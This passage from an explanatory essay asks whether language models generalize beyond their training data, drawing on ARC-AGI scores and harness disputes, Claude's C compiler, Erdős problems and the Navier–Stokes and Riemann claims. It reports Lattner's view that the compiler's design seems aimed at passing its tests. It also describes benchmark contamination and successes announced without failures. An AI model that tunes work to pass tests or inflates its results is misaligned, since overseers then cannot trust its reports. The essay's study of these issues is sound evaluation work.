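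Experienced players can also have trouble with changed rules. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg altered the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play against a computer. Deep changes to the structure of the game disrupted the experts more than the novices, though the experts still played better. Bilalić and colleagues point out that an expert at bridge isn't an expert at the altered game.

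So people learn new games partly by adapting old patterns, and they slow down when the patterns don't apply, but they usually finish. The players of the redrawn video game took ten times as long but still worked out what to do, without anyone preparing them. Only tests with unfamiliar rules can show whether models can do this too.

The critics' hardest point to answer is that people created chess, calculus and molecular biology when there were no examples of them to learn from. Culture can't explain this, because people had to produce the culture first, and the genome, at 6 billion bits, could not have contained that knowledge.

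However, humanity achieved this over thousands of years. Very few people start a new field, and those who do usually combine ideas that others have already published. They also get new data from the world through experiments and failed attempts. A fairer comparison than one model answering one prompt would give many models a long time, a way to test their ideas and a record of earlier results. The history of science shows that human generalization can go far beyond its starting material step by step, but it doesn't show that the average person can do so alone, or that models can't.

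### Comparing people and models fairly

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of *anthropocentric bias* in such comparisons. One is to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test, even though something else about the test may have caused the failure. The other is to deny that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people.

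Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, found an example of the first mistake in research on sentences with clauses nested inside each other. Models had seemed worse than people in studies that gave the people instructions and practice but gave the models neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with less material than the human training, they did better than the people had.

The second mistake also affects the double-standard objection, which defends models by saying they work as experts do. A chess master's templates and a language model's patterns could share little beyond the name. If a method doesn't have to be human to count, resembling human methods is a weak defence. The relevant questions are how often the method works, on which problems, and whether the solver notices when it has failed.

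The objection shows that retrieving a pattern doesn't rule out competence, since chess masters retrieve patterns and are clearly competent. It gives no reason, however, to believe that models generalize as far as people. Two solvers can both depend on templates while one is much better at rejecting a template that doesn't fit or building a new one. To compare them, researchers would have to change the same tasks in the same ways for both, allow similar practice, and measure how much of its original performance each keeps. Gobet and Simon did this with mirrored boards for chess players of different strengths, and the masters and amateurs kept almost the same share of their original performance.

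## Puzzles designed to be absent from the web

Comparing people and models on unfamiliar rules requires puzzles that neither has practised. In 2019, François Chollet published a set of such puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. He said in 2024 that each puzzle would be new even to someone who had memorized the internet. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two harder versions, and ARC-AGI is now the longest-running attempt to build a test that training data can't cover. Models now score above 90 percent on the first two versions, and in September 2026 one scored close to 100 percent on the third, though only in one of two test setups.

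### How a puzzle works

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input and has two attempts at producing the output. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), people wrote all the puzzles, and each has its own rule. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which children typically have before the age of four. It includes the idea of an object, simple counting, and the difference between inside and outside.

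Here is a made-up puzzle in this style. The first input has three blue shapes. The largest is a ring, which is red in the output. The rule might be to turn the largest shape red or to turn rings red. The second pair has a small ring and a large solid block, and only the ring turns red, so size doesn't matter. In the third pair, two rings turn red, but a C-shape stays blue. The rule must be that a shape turns red if it completely encloses some space. If the test input contains a lopsided loop and a spiral, the solver should turn the loop red and leave the spiral blue.

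Memorizing this answer wouldn't help with the next puzzle, which has a different rule. In 2019 there were also few similar puzzles to practise on. ARC-AGI therefore guarded well against the item claim and, at first, against the practice claim. It can't exclude the assembly claim, because any puzzle that untrained people can solve has to consist of ideas they already have, such as enclosed spaces and changes of colour.

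### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the example pairs with small games. Each game has a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which the player changes by pressing a few keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. In the game tu93, for example, the player has to discover how to get through a maze, how to deal with guards, and how the patrols move. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

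The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They also compared their games with each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. This check shows that the games differ from each other, but not that they differ from everything in a model's training data, which ARC Prize hasn't seen.

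Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The private games are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public ones should help less with them. ARC Prize tests leading models on 55 "semi-private" games. It has to send these to the developers' servers, which creates a small risk of a leak. It reserves the other 55 for a competition.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level, it is

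$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the model's number of actions. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so a model that completes only the first of five levels can score at most 7 percent on that game. A total below 1 percent therefore means that a model was slow and rarely got far. It doesn't mean that the model learned nothing about the games.

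The human scores are also easy to misread. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that people reliably score above 90 percent, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the test logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

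The human baseline has also changed. At launch it was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 percent. ARC Prize's April revision uses roughly the median player among those who completed a level, and the same model now scores 0.50 percent, probably because this baseline is easier.

### The scores

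The 2020 score comes from an earlier competition on the website Kaggle. ARC Prize ran or verified all the other tests in this table.

| Version | Date | System | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | About 20% | Private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Competition winner | 53.5% | Private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | Semi-private puzzles |
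| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | Semi-private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Competition winner (NVARC) | 24.0% | Private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | Semi-private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Semi-private games, standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private games, standard harness |
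| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Semi-private games, standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private games, standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private games, OpenAI's context management |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's own coverage, points out that the fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 percent.

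Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for far longer than scores on its successors. They remained below 20 percent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), even though hundreds of the puzzles had been public since 2019 and language models had grown enormously. A few hundred examples on the web were evidently not enough for models to solve the private puzzles, so something else must have raised the scores.

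### What raised them

One cause is practice on a much larger scale. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model invents new puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to densely cover the space of likely rules. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles.

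Another cause is *test-time training*, in which a system adjusts a model's parameters on a puzzle's example pairs before answering it. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) traces the method to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who were using it in 2023. The method produced the winning scores in 2024 and 2025.

CompressARC is an extreme case, a network with only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from random numbers and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, searching for the shortest description of the example pairs. It solved 20 percent of the puzzles in an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Since it had no training data beyond the puzzle, coverage can't explain those successes. But its designers knew what ARC puzzles look like and could choose a network structure that suits grids. It also solved only 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

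Reasoning models improved by writing more before they answered. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while a version with a much larger budget used 138,000. The company Poetiq built software that has a model propose a solution, check it against the puzzle's example pairs and try again. This checking is possible because a wrong rule usually fails on at least one pair. Chollet and colleagues report that the software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

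### The harness dispute

On ARC-AGI-3, the harness matters as much as the model. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after studying a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 percent on another, evidently because the harness contained strategies that suited only some games. Practice on the exact games helps even more. In Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 public levels with a perfect score when it could use notes from its earlier runs. ARC Prize keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard for this reason.

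OpenAI objected that the official harness handicapped its models. The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted these settings because OpenAI hadn't developed them for this benchmark and offers them to all its API customers. He still rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test.

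When ARC Prize tested Astra at the highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 98.6 percent with OpenAI's context management. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2 and 96.7 percent. (The 99.9 percent came from an intermediate setting.) The model and its training data were the same each time, so most of its failures in the standard harness can't have come from gaps in its training data. They came largely from the loss of its earlier reasoning. People who play the games remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the higher figure is the better comparison with them. Some of the very low scores from earlier in 2026 were therefore also weaker evidence than they seemed that models can't handle new rules.

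### Had the models absorbed the format?

ARC Prize found signs that training data had come to cover the first two versions of its ARC-AGI benchmark. Its test gives models the grids as numbers and mentions neither ARC-AGI nor the colours the numbers stand for. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC puzzles are well represented in the model's training data. They couldn't tell whether Google had trained on the puzzles deliberately, or how much the training had raised the model's score.

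The colour code shows that the model recognized the format, which it could have picked up from public puzzles and discussions of them. It doesn't show that the model knew the rules of the private puzzles. ARC Prize worries that dense practice can make the private puzzles resemble the training data even if none of them leaked.

This led ARC Prize to a version of the coverage view, in which reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers it sufficiently and there is an exact way to check answers. In this account, the models still depend on training for specific tasks, but they learn chains of reasoning instead of answers. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge in this way. The chess studies suggest that this overstates the difference, since chess masters' skill depends heavily on patterns from their own game.

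The closest thing to an outside check on ARC-AGI-3 is Guanghan Ning's test of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format had become public. ARC Prize had credited the model's record score to better logical reasoning. Ning then tested it on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern fits training on data from the same genre.

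Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can state a game's rules before taking any action must be relying on knowledge of similar games, so that result, at least, supports the practice claim.

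### Two readings of Astra's result

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra's result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization". It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The report doesn't examine whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

Developers may have brought a once-novel kind of task into distribution. The timing fits this explanation. ARC Prize previewed the format in July 2025 and released the full benchmark in March 2026, and the best score in the standard harness then rose from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in under six months. ARC-AGI-2 had followed a similar course. Developers had a strong reason to generate practice games, and the Witness results suggest that Anthropic may have done so. But we would also expect rapid progress if models were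 getting better at reasoning in general, so we can't tell from the timing which explanation is right.

On the other reading, the models worked out hidden rules they had never seen. The private games differ from the public ones by design, so memorized solutions to public games wouldn't have been enough. Astra also seemed to investigate the games. It kept notes in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were and which actions to take next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote one program to navigate the maze in tu93, others for the guards and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. A model that retrieved a solution wouldn't need to do this, although Astra could have learned the habit from practice on other games.

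With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and AI. Astra may need fewer actions because it draws better conclusions from each one. But practice could also explain the result, since someone who had already played thousands of similar games would explore less than a member of the public at a testing centre.

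The two readings are compatible if practice on many invented games teaches a model how to find rules. The format would then be in-distribution, while the particular rules of a private game might still be new. This seems the most likely explanation of the scores. How much generalization they show depends on how closely the practice games resembled the private ones, and nobody outside the companies can compare them. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's training data. Outsiders also can't completely rule out a leak of the semi-private games, which ARC Prize had been sending to developers since March.

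An experiment like the one on CLIP would be more informative. OpenAI could train a version of Astra without any grid games and measure how much of the score remained. Outsiders can only build more games of unfamiliar kinds and test the model on them before developers have time to respond.

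## Disputed successes in software, mathematics and science

The makers of ARC-AGI had to invent puzzles that the web didn't contain. Unsolved problems and large projects that nobody has done before are already new. In 2026, language models wrote a working compiler and settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. At first sight, training data coverage doesn't easily explain these results.

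A solution can be missing from the training data in two ways. The *answer* is absent if no training text contains the solution, and the *method* is absent if the data also lacks the techniques that lead to it. The answer to the train problem with new numbers may well be absent, but the method is in school algebra books. If a proper search of the literature confirms that a problem is open, its answer is absent, but the method may not be.

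### A C compiler in Rust

A compiler translates the programs people write into instructions a processor can carry out. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C in Rust. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, and it passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

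Carlini left the coding to the agents and put most of his effort into the tests. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. He solved this by giving them a correct compiler to compare theirs with, the established C compiler GCC. His harness compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the result ran, the bug wasn't in Claude's share of the files. If it crashed, the agents could hand more files back to GCC until they found the cause.

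He calls the result a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access during the work. The term usually means that the engineers have never seen the product they are reproducing. Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up code, but doesn't remove what it learned in training.

Jeremy Howard, who did early work on language models, made this objection in a podcast interview. He said existing compilers were in the training data many times over, so rewriting one in Rust is interpolation between compiler code and Rust code. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, mostly agrees about the code's origins. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) examined the published code, found "nothing novel" in it, and concluded that Claude had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC.

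A standard design would be weak evidence of translation, since students learn the same design. But the code also uses LLVM's names for concepts, such as GetElementPtr and Mem2Reg, and a compiler would work just as well with other names. Howard adds a second-hand report from Lattner that Claude's compiler repeats a decision that Lattner now considers a mistake and that no other compiler shares. Repeating such an unusual mistake would suggest copying.

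Lattner nevertheless calls the compiler real progress, because the model kept many interdependent parts consistent. He thinks it is ridiculous to criticize Claude for learning from earlier compilers, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang. His more serious criticism is that several design choices seem aimed at passing the tests, so he expects the compiler to do poorly on programs the tests don't include.

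The best argument for generalization comes from earlier models. Carlini had given the same project to the whole Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. GCC and LLVM are decades old and were presumably in every model's training data, so their presence there can't explain why only the newest model succeeded. Better generalization could explain it, but so could more training on long programming tasks, and Anthropic hasn't published which tasks it trained its models on.

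One of the failures is also a problem for the coverage view. To start Linux on a common type of PC, a compiler must produce some 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. Claude's version took up more than 60, and Carlini couldn't get the agents to fix it, so the compiler calls GCC for this step. If Lattner is right that GCC's code was in the training data, the model couldn't reproduce a working solution it had been trained on. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* would have to explain why GCC's solution wasn't similar enough.

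Anthropic published the compiler's full history, so anyone can measure how closely its functions match those in LLVM and GCC. That would show how much Claude translated from those compilers, but not whether it could have written its own without them. A better test would give the same agents the same budget to write a compiler for a newly invented language whose rules conflict with C's, with handwritten tests and no existing compiler to consult.

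### Ten problems that people had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects at erdosproblems.com. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

According to a news report reposted on SoylentNews, Weil had described the problems as "open for decades". Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and the OpenAI researchers who had repeated the claim admitted the mistake. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom started the list because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten.

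In this verified case, people mistook retrieval for discovery. The answers had been in the literature all along, so they were not absent even in the first sense. The episode provides less evidence about how models solve problems, because GPT-5 worked as a search tool. It doesn't show that the model had memorized those papers, or what it would do with a problem that had no published solution.

This case offers little evidence of generalization beyond the skill of recognizing a problem that an old paper states in other terms. The mathematician Terence Tao considered such literature searches the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. The dispute ended quickly because anyone could read the papers that settled it. If a problem really is open, no document can prove that it is, so someone has to judge that no solution exists anywhere.

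### Sixty-eight open problems with a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, created a more careful test. Out of 652 problems that were still open on the site, Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Each had to be important enough that a person who solved it could publish the solution in a high-level journal. The resulting benchmark has 68 conjectures and works as follows:

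1. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. The model has to prove the conjecture or its opposite.
2. The model has no internet access. It gets mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.
3. It has one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours.
4. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms.

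A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this run, at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the harness had underestimated Astra's prices and let it overspend.

Their evidence of novelty is Bloom's knowledge of the literature and a comparison of dates. Nobody knew a solution to any of the problems in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, gives June 2026 as the latest training cutoff among the models tested. The events of October 2025 could cast doubt on the word "open" on Bloom's site, but mathematicians have given most of these 68 problems a lot of attention in recent decades, so an overlooked solution is much less likely than for an obscure problem.

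These checks cover only the answer. The benchmark does not exclude known methods, and it gives the models hundreds of thousands of papers that describe them.

Epoch AI, the research organization behind the benchmark, then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once.

| Problem | Question, informally | Result | Successful attempts | Approach |
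|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every group chosen from n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | Linear algebra |
| 74 | Can an infinite network need infinitely many colours if all its finite parts are very nearly two-colourable? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | Elementary induction |
| 126 | Must the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers involve many more primes than log n? | Proved | 4 of 4 | Short elementary arguments |
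| 548 | Does every network with enough lines contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | Counting in two ways |
| 571 | Can certain limits on the number of lines in a network grow at any rational rate from 1 up to 2? | Proved | 1 of 3 | Hard, and not yet well understood |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest open problem on the list. It concerns how small the largest number can be in a set of n positive whole numbers if no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet this condition, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number is about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

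In Bloom's first assessment, the four proofs of problem 126 contain three distinct arguments, and so do the six disproofs of problem 74. A model that had memorized a forgotten solution would be more likely to repeat it, so the variety is some evidence that the answers were not in the training data. However, a model could also build several proofs from well-known techniques.

### An absent answer with a familiar method

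The proof of Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to show what is new in it. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture states that every graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points. For example, if k is 3 and n is 4, the graph must have more than two lines. Any three lines between four points include two that share a point, and those two lines form the only tree with three points.

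According to Adamczewski and Bloom's summary, Astra's proof counts pairs. Each pair consists of an ordering of the n points and a position j, such that a line joins the first point to the point in position j. If the graph has m lines, the number of pairs is

$$2m(n-1)!$$

because any point can come first, the other points then have (n − 1)! possible orders, and the points' line counts add up to 2m. Astra then used induction to show that, for any tree T with k points, the same number is at most

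$$C(T) + (k-2)\,n!$$

C(T) counts the pairs in which the points up to position j contain a copy of T that starts from the first point. If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero, which gives 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, or m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must therefore contain T.

Induction and counting the same things in two ways are both standard techniques. An advocate of coverage can say that the training data contained the method and Astra applied it. An advocate of generalization can reply that the hard part was deciding what to count, which mathematicians who knew both techniques had failed to do for more than 60 years. Both agree that the training data contained the techniques but not the answer, so they disagree only about whether the idea for how to use a method is part of the method, much as they did over the problem with the late trains.

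Adamczewski and Bloom write that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a known method with a small change that everyone had missed. They cite Tao's description of contamination as a matter of degree. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution, and towards the other it recombines known results in ways that can be legitimate research.

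The problems that AI had solved before this benchmark vary in the same way. Bloom considers many of them obscure questions whose solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, whose solution he calls a watershed. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that its model had disproved one of these, the unit distance conjecture. Both judgements come from an expert reading the proofs, and no one could have distinguished the two groups just by knowing that the problems were open.

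### Successes without the number of attempts

Tao also complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) observes that the most impressive results had come from inside AI companies, which disclosed little about how they got them.

In Epoch AI's additional attempts, Astra succeeded 14 times out of 20 on the five problems it solved and failed all 172 attempts on 56 other problems. Its overall success rate was about 7 percent, but it would have appeared to be 70 percent if Epoch AI had reported only the five solved problems. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

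A correct proof found on the hundredth attempt is as new as one found on the first, but the missing failures affect what can be inferred about the model. Because Lean rejects wrong proofs automatically, a model that is rarely right can still steadily produce correct results given enough attempts. Evidence that models mostly fail on problems for which the literature offers no promising technique would also support the coverage view, but a list of successes can't provide it.

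The number of attempts can't fully explain these successes, however. OpenAI's largest published effort, on the Navier–Stokes equations, used 130 billion output tokens. Even if every token had tested a complete sequence, that would have covered only about a billionth of the 10²⁰ ways to choose one of ten rules at each of 20 steps. So the models are somehow good at choosing which combinations to try.

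### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an unreleased model had proved that such a breakdown can happen.

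OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem involved about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's public prices that this cost $6 million to $10 million. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the result into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

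The prize problem had no known solution, but it was close to being solved, so it is a less clear case of an answer missing from the training data than it appears. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on it with AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI began its own work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems.

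Buckmaster believes that OpenAI, or perhaps its agents, knew far more about his approach than the company admits. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. If he is right, the model got the method in a way that no check of published literature would detect. But the pair's finished result concerned the Euler equations, a related but different problem, so even full knowledge of it would not have provided the answer.

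Mathematicians generally accept OpenAI's result because the Lean code passes the checker, but they have more trouble with the 166-page paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the code and found that they don't match. For instance, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of its source than of the result, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

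Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch makes novelty especially hard to judge, because mathematicians look for new ideas in the paper, but the certainty comes from the code. Several mathematicians told NPR that the paper is nearly unreadable and doesn't indicate which parts are routine, so it is too early to say whether the method was new.

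What OpenAI solved is also disputed. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, with no outside force acting on the fluid. Five days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that their proof depends on a numerical certificate that was still unpublished.

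The 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged would be the deciding evidence about its proof. They should show which published ideas the agents started from and how many approaches the agents abandoned. Logs of everything the agents could access would confirm or rule out Buckmaster's suspicion.

In October, OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts. By the end of that month, Epoch AI listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them through this release, and linked to OpenAI's Lean proofs. Bloom had chosen those problems in August, so they form a set fixed in advance, which OpenAI's release lacks. The other 51 were still unsolved, though OpenAI may not have tried them all. A Lean proof of an agreed statement leaves little doubt about the result, but people still need to check the written manuscripts and compare them with earlier work.

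### Yang–Mills and the Riemann Hypothesis

A later result comes closer to a documented case in which the training data contained the method but not the answer. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and another Millennium problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and has a property called a mass gap. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November a committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof of the first part. They checked that the Lean code corresponds to the problem, but they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hasn't released.

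That proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, found Balaban's programme very complex but saw no obvious obstacle to completing it. He believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. Completing such a programme would be very valuable, but the model's training data already contained the plan. Witten thinks the mass gap has no similar starting point and that a proof is probably a long way off, which would make it a better test.

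The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, may already be such a test. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians value the problem partly because they are fairly sure solving it requires new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers. As of 25 November, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis.

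If Tao's expectation was right and the proof holds, the proof should contain a method that the training data lacked. Someone would still have to establish whether Alpöge or Claude supplied that method. Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he can't yet explain. The full record of their exchanges would show which ideas were Claude's, and mathematicians would then have to compare those ideas with the existing literature.

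### The enzyme system

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, and claims of discovery depend more on what researchers already knew and when they knew it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. If the system was unknown to science, no training data should have described it.

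A research group in Copenhagen disputes this account. According to The New York Times, the group says it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. A literature search would miss unpublished findings, so the system could look new to anyone outside the group.

On the coverage reading, the answer came from the Copenhagen researchers. Their findings could have reached the model through a prompt, or through later training if the company used their conversations for it. A model that reads an answer in its prompt doesn't need to have stored anything. On the other reading, Claude worked the system out from public data without the group's findings. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, and discussing a subject with one user doesn't by itself give a model access to that conversation when it talks to another.

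A laboratory experiment can confirm that the enzymes work as described, but not where the idea came from. Tracing the idea would require dated transcripts of the Copenhagen group's conversations and of Anthropic's project, a list of the files Claude could open, and the model's training cutoff. Anthropic would also have to disclose whether any of the group's conversations entered the training data.

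## Whether the coverage explanation can be tested

Disputes like those over the compiler and the enzyme system are hard to settle partly because the coverage view can be made to fit almost any result. If a model succeeds, advocates can say that its training data contained something similar, and if it fails, they can say that the data didn't. Critics therefore object that no result could count against the view.

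### Explaining failures afterwards

*Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a forum post from 2026, collects excerpts from the interview in which Howard discussed Claude's compiler. Howard says that models can't really extrapolate beyond their training distribution, but that the distribution is so large, and offers so many ways to interpolate, that nobody yet knows how much this limits them. In his own research, he says, a model goes from very clever to "worse than stupid" several times a day. He takes this as a sign that he has left the training distribution, and sees no point in continuing the conversation.

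One commenter on the post replied that "inside the training distribution" may exclude nothing if it includes every recombination of what people have written. Once a model has failed, it is easy to blame a gap in its training data. The commenter considers that explanation empty if nobody could have said beforehand which tasks the model would fail, and doubts that anybody can.

The commenter thinks models usually fail because they lack context, such as what the user needs and which approaches have already failed. Howard's research problems are probably both rare in the training data and hard to describe, so his experience fits either explanation. The context explanation can be made to fit any failure just as easily, by saying that the model needed to know more. But a user can test it by supplying the missing information and asking again, whereas testing Howard's explanation requires evidence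 about the training data.

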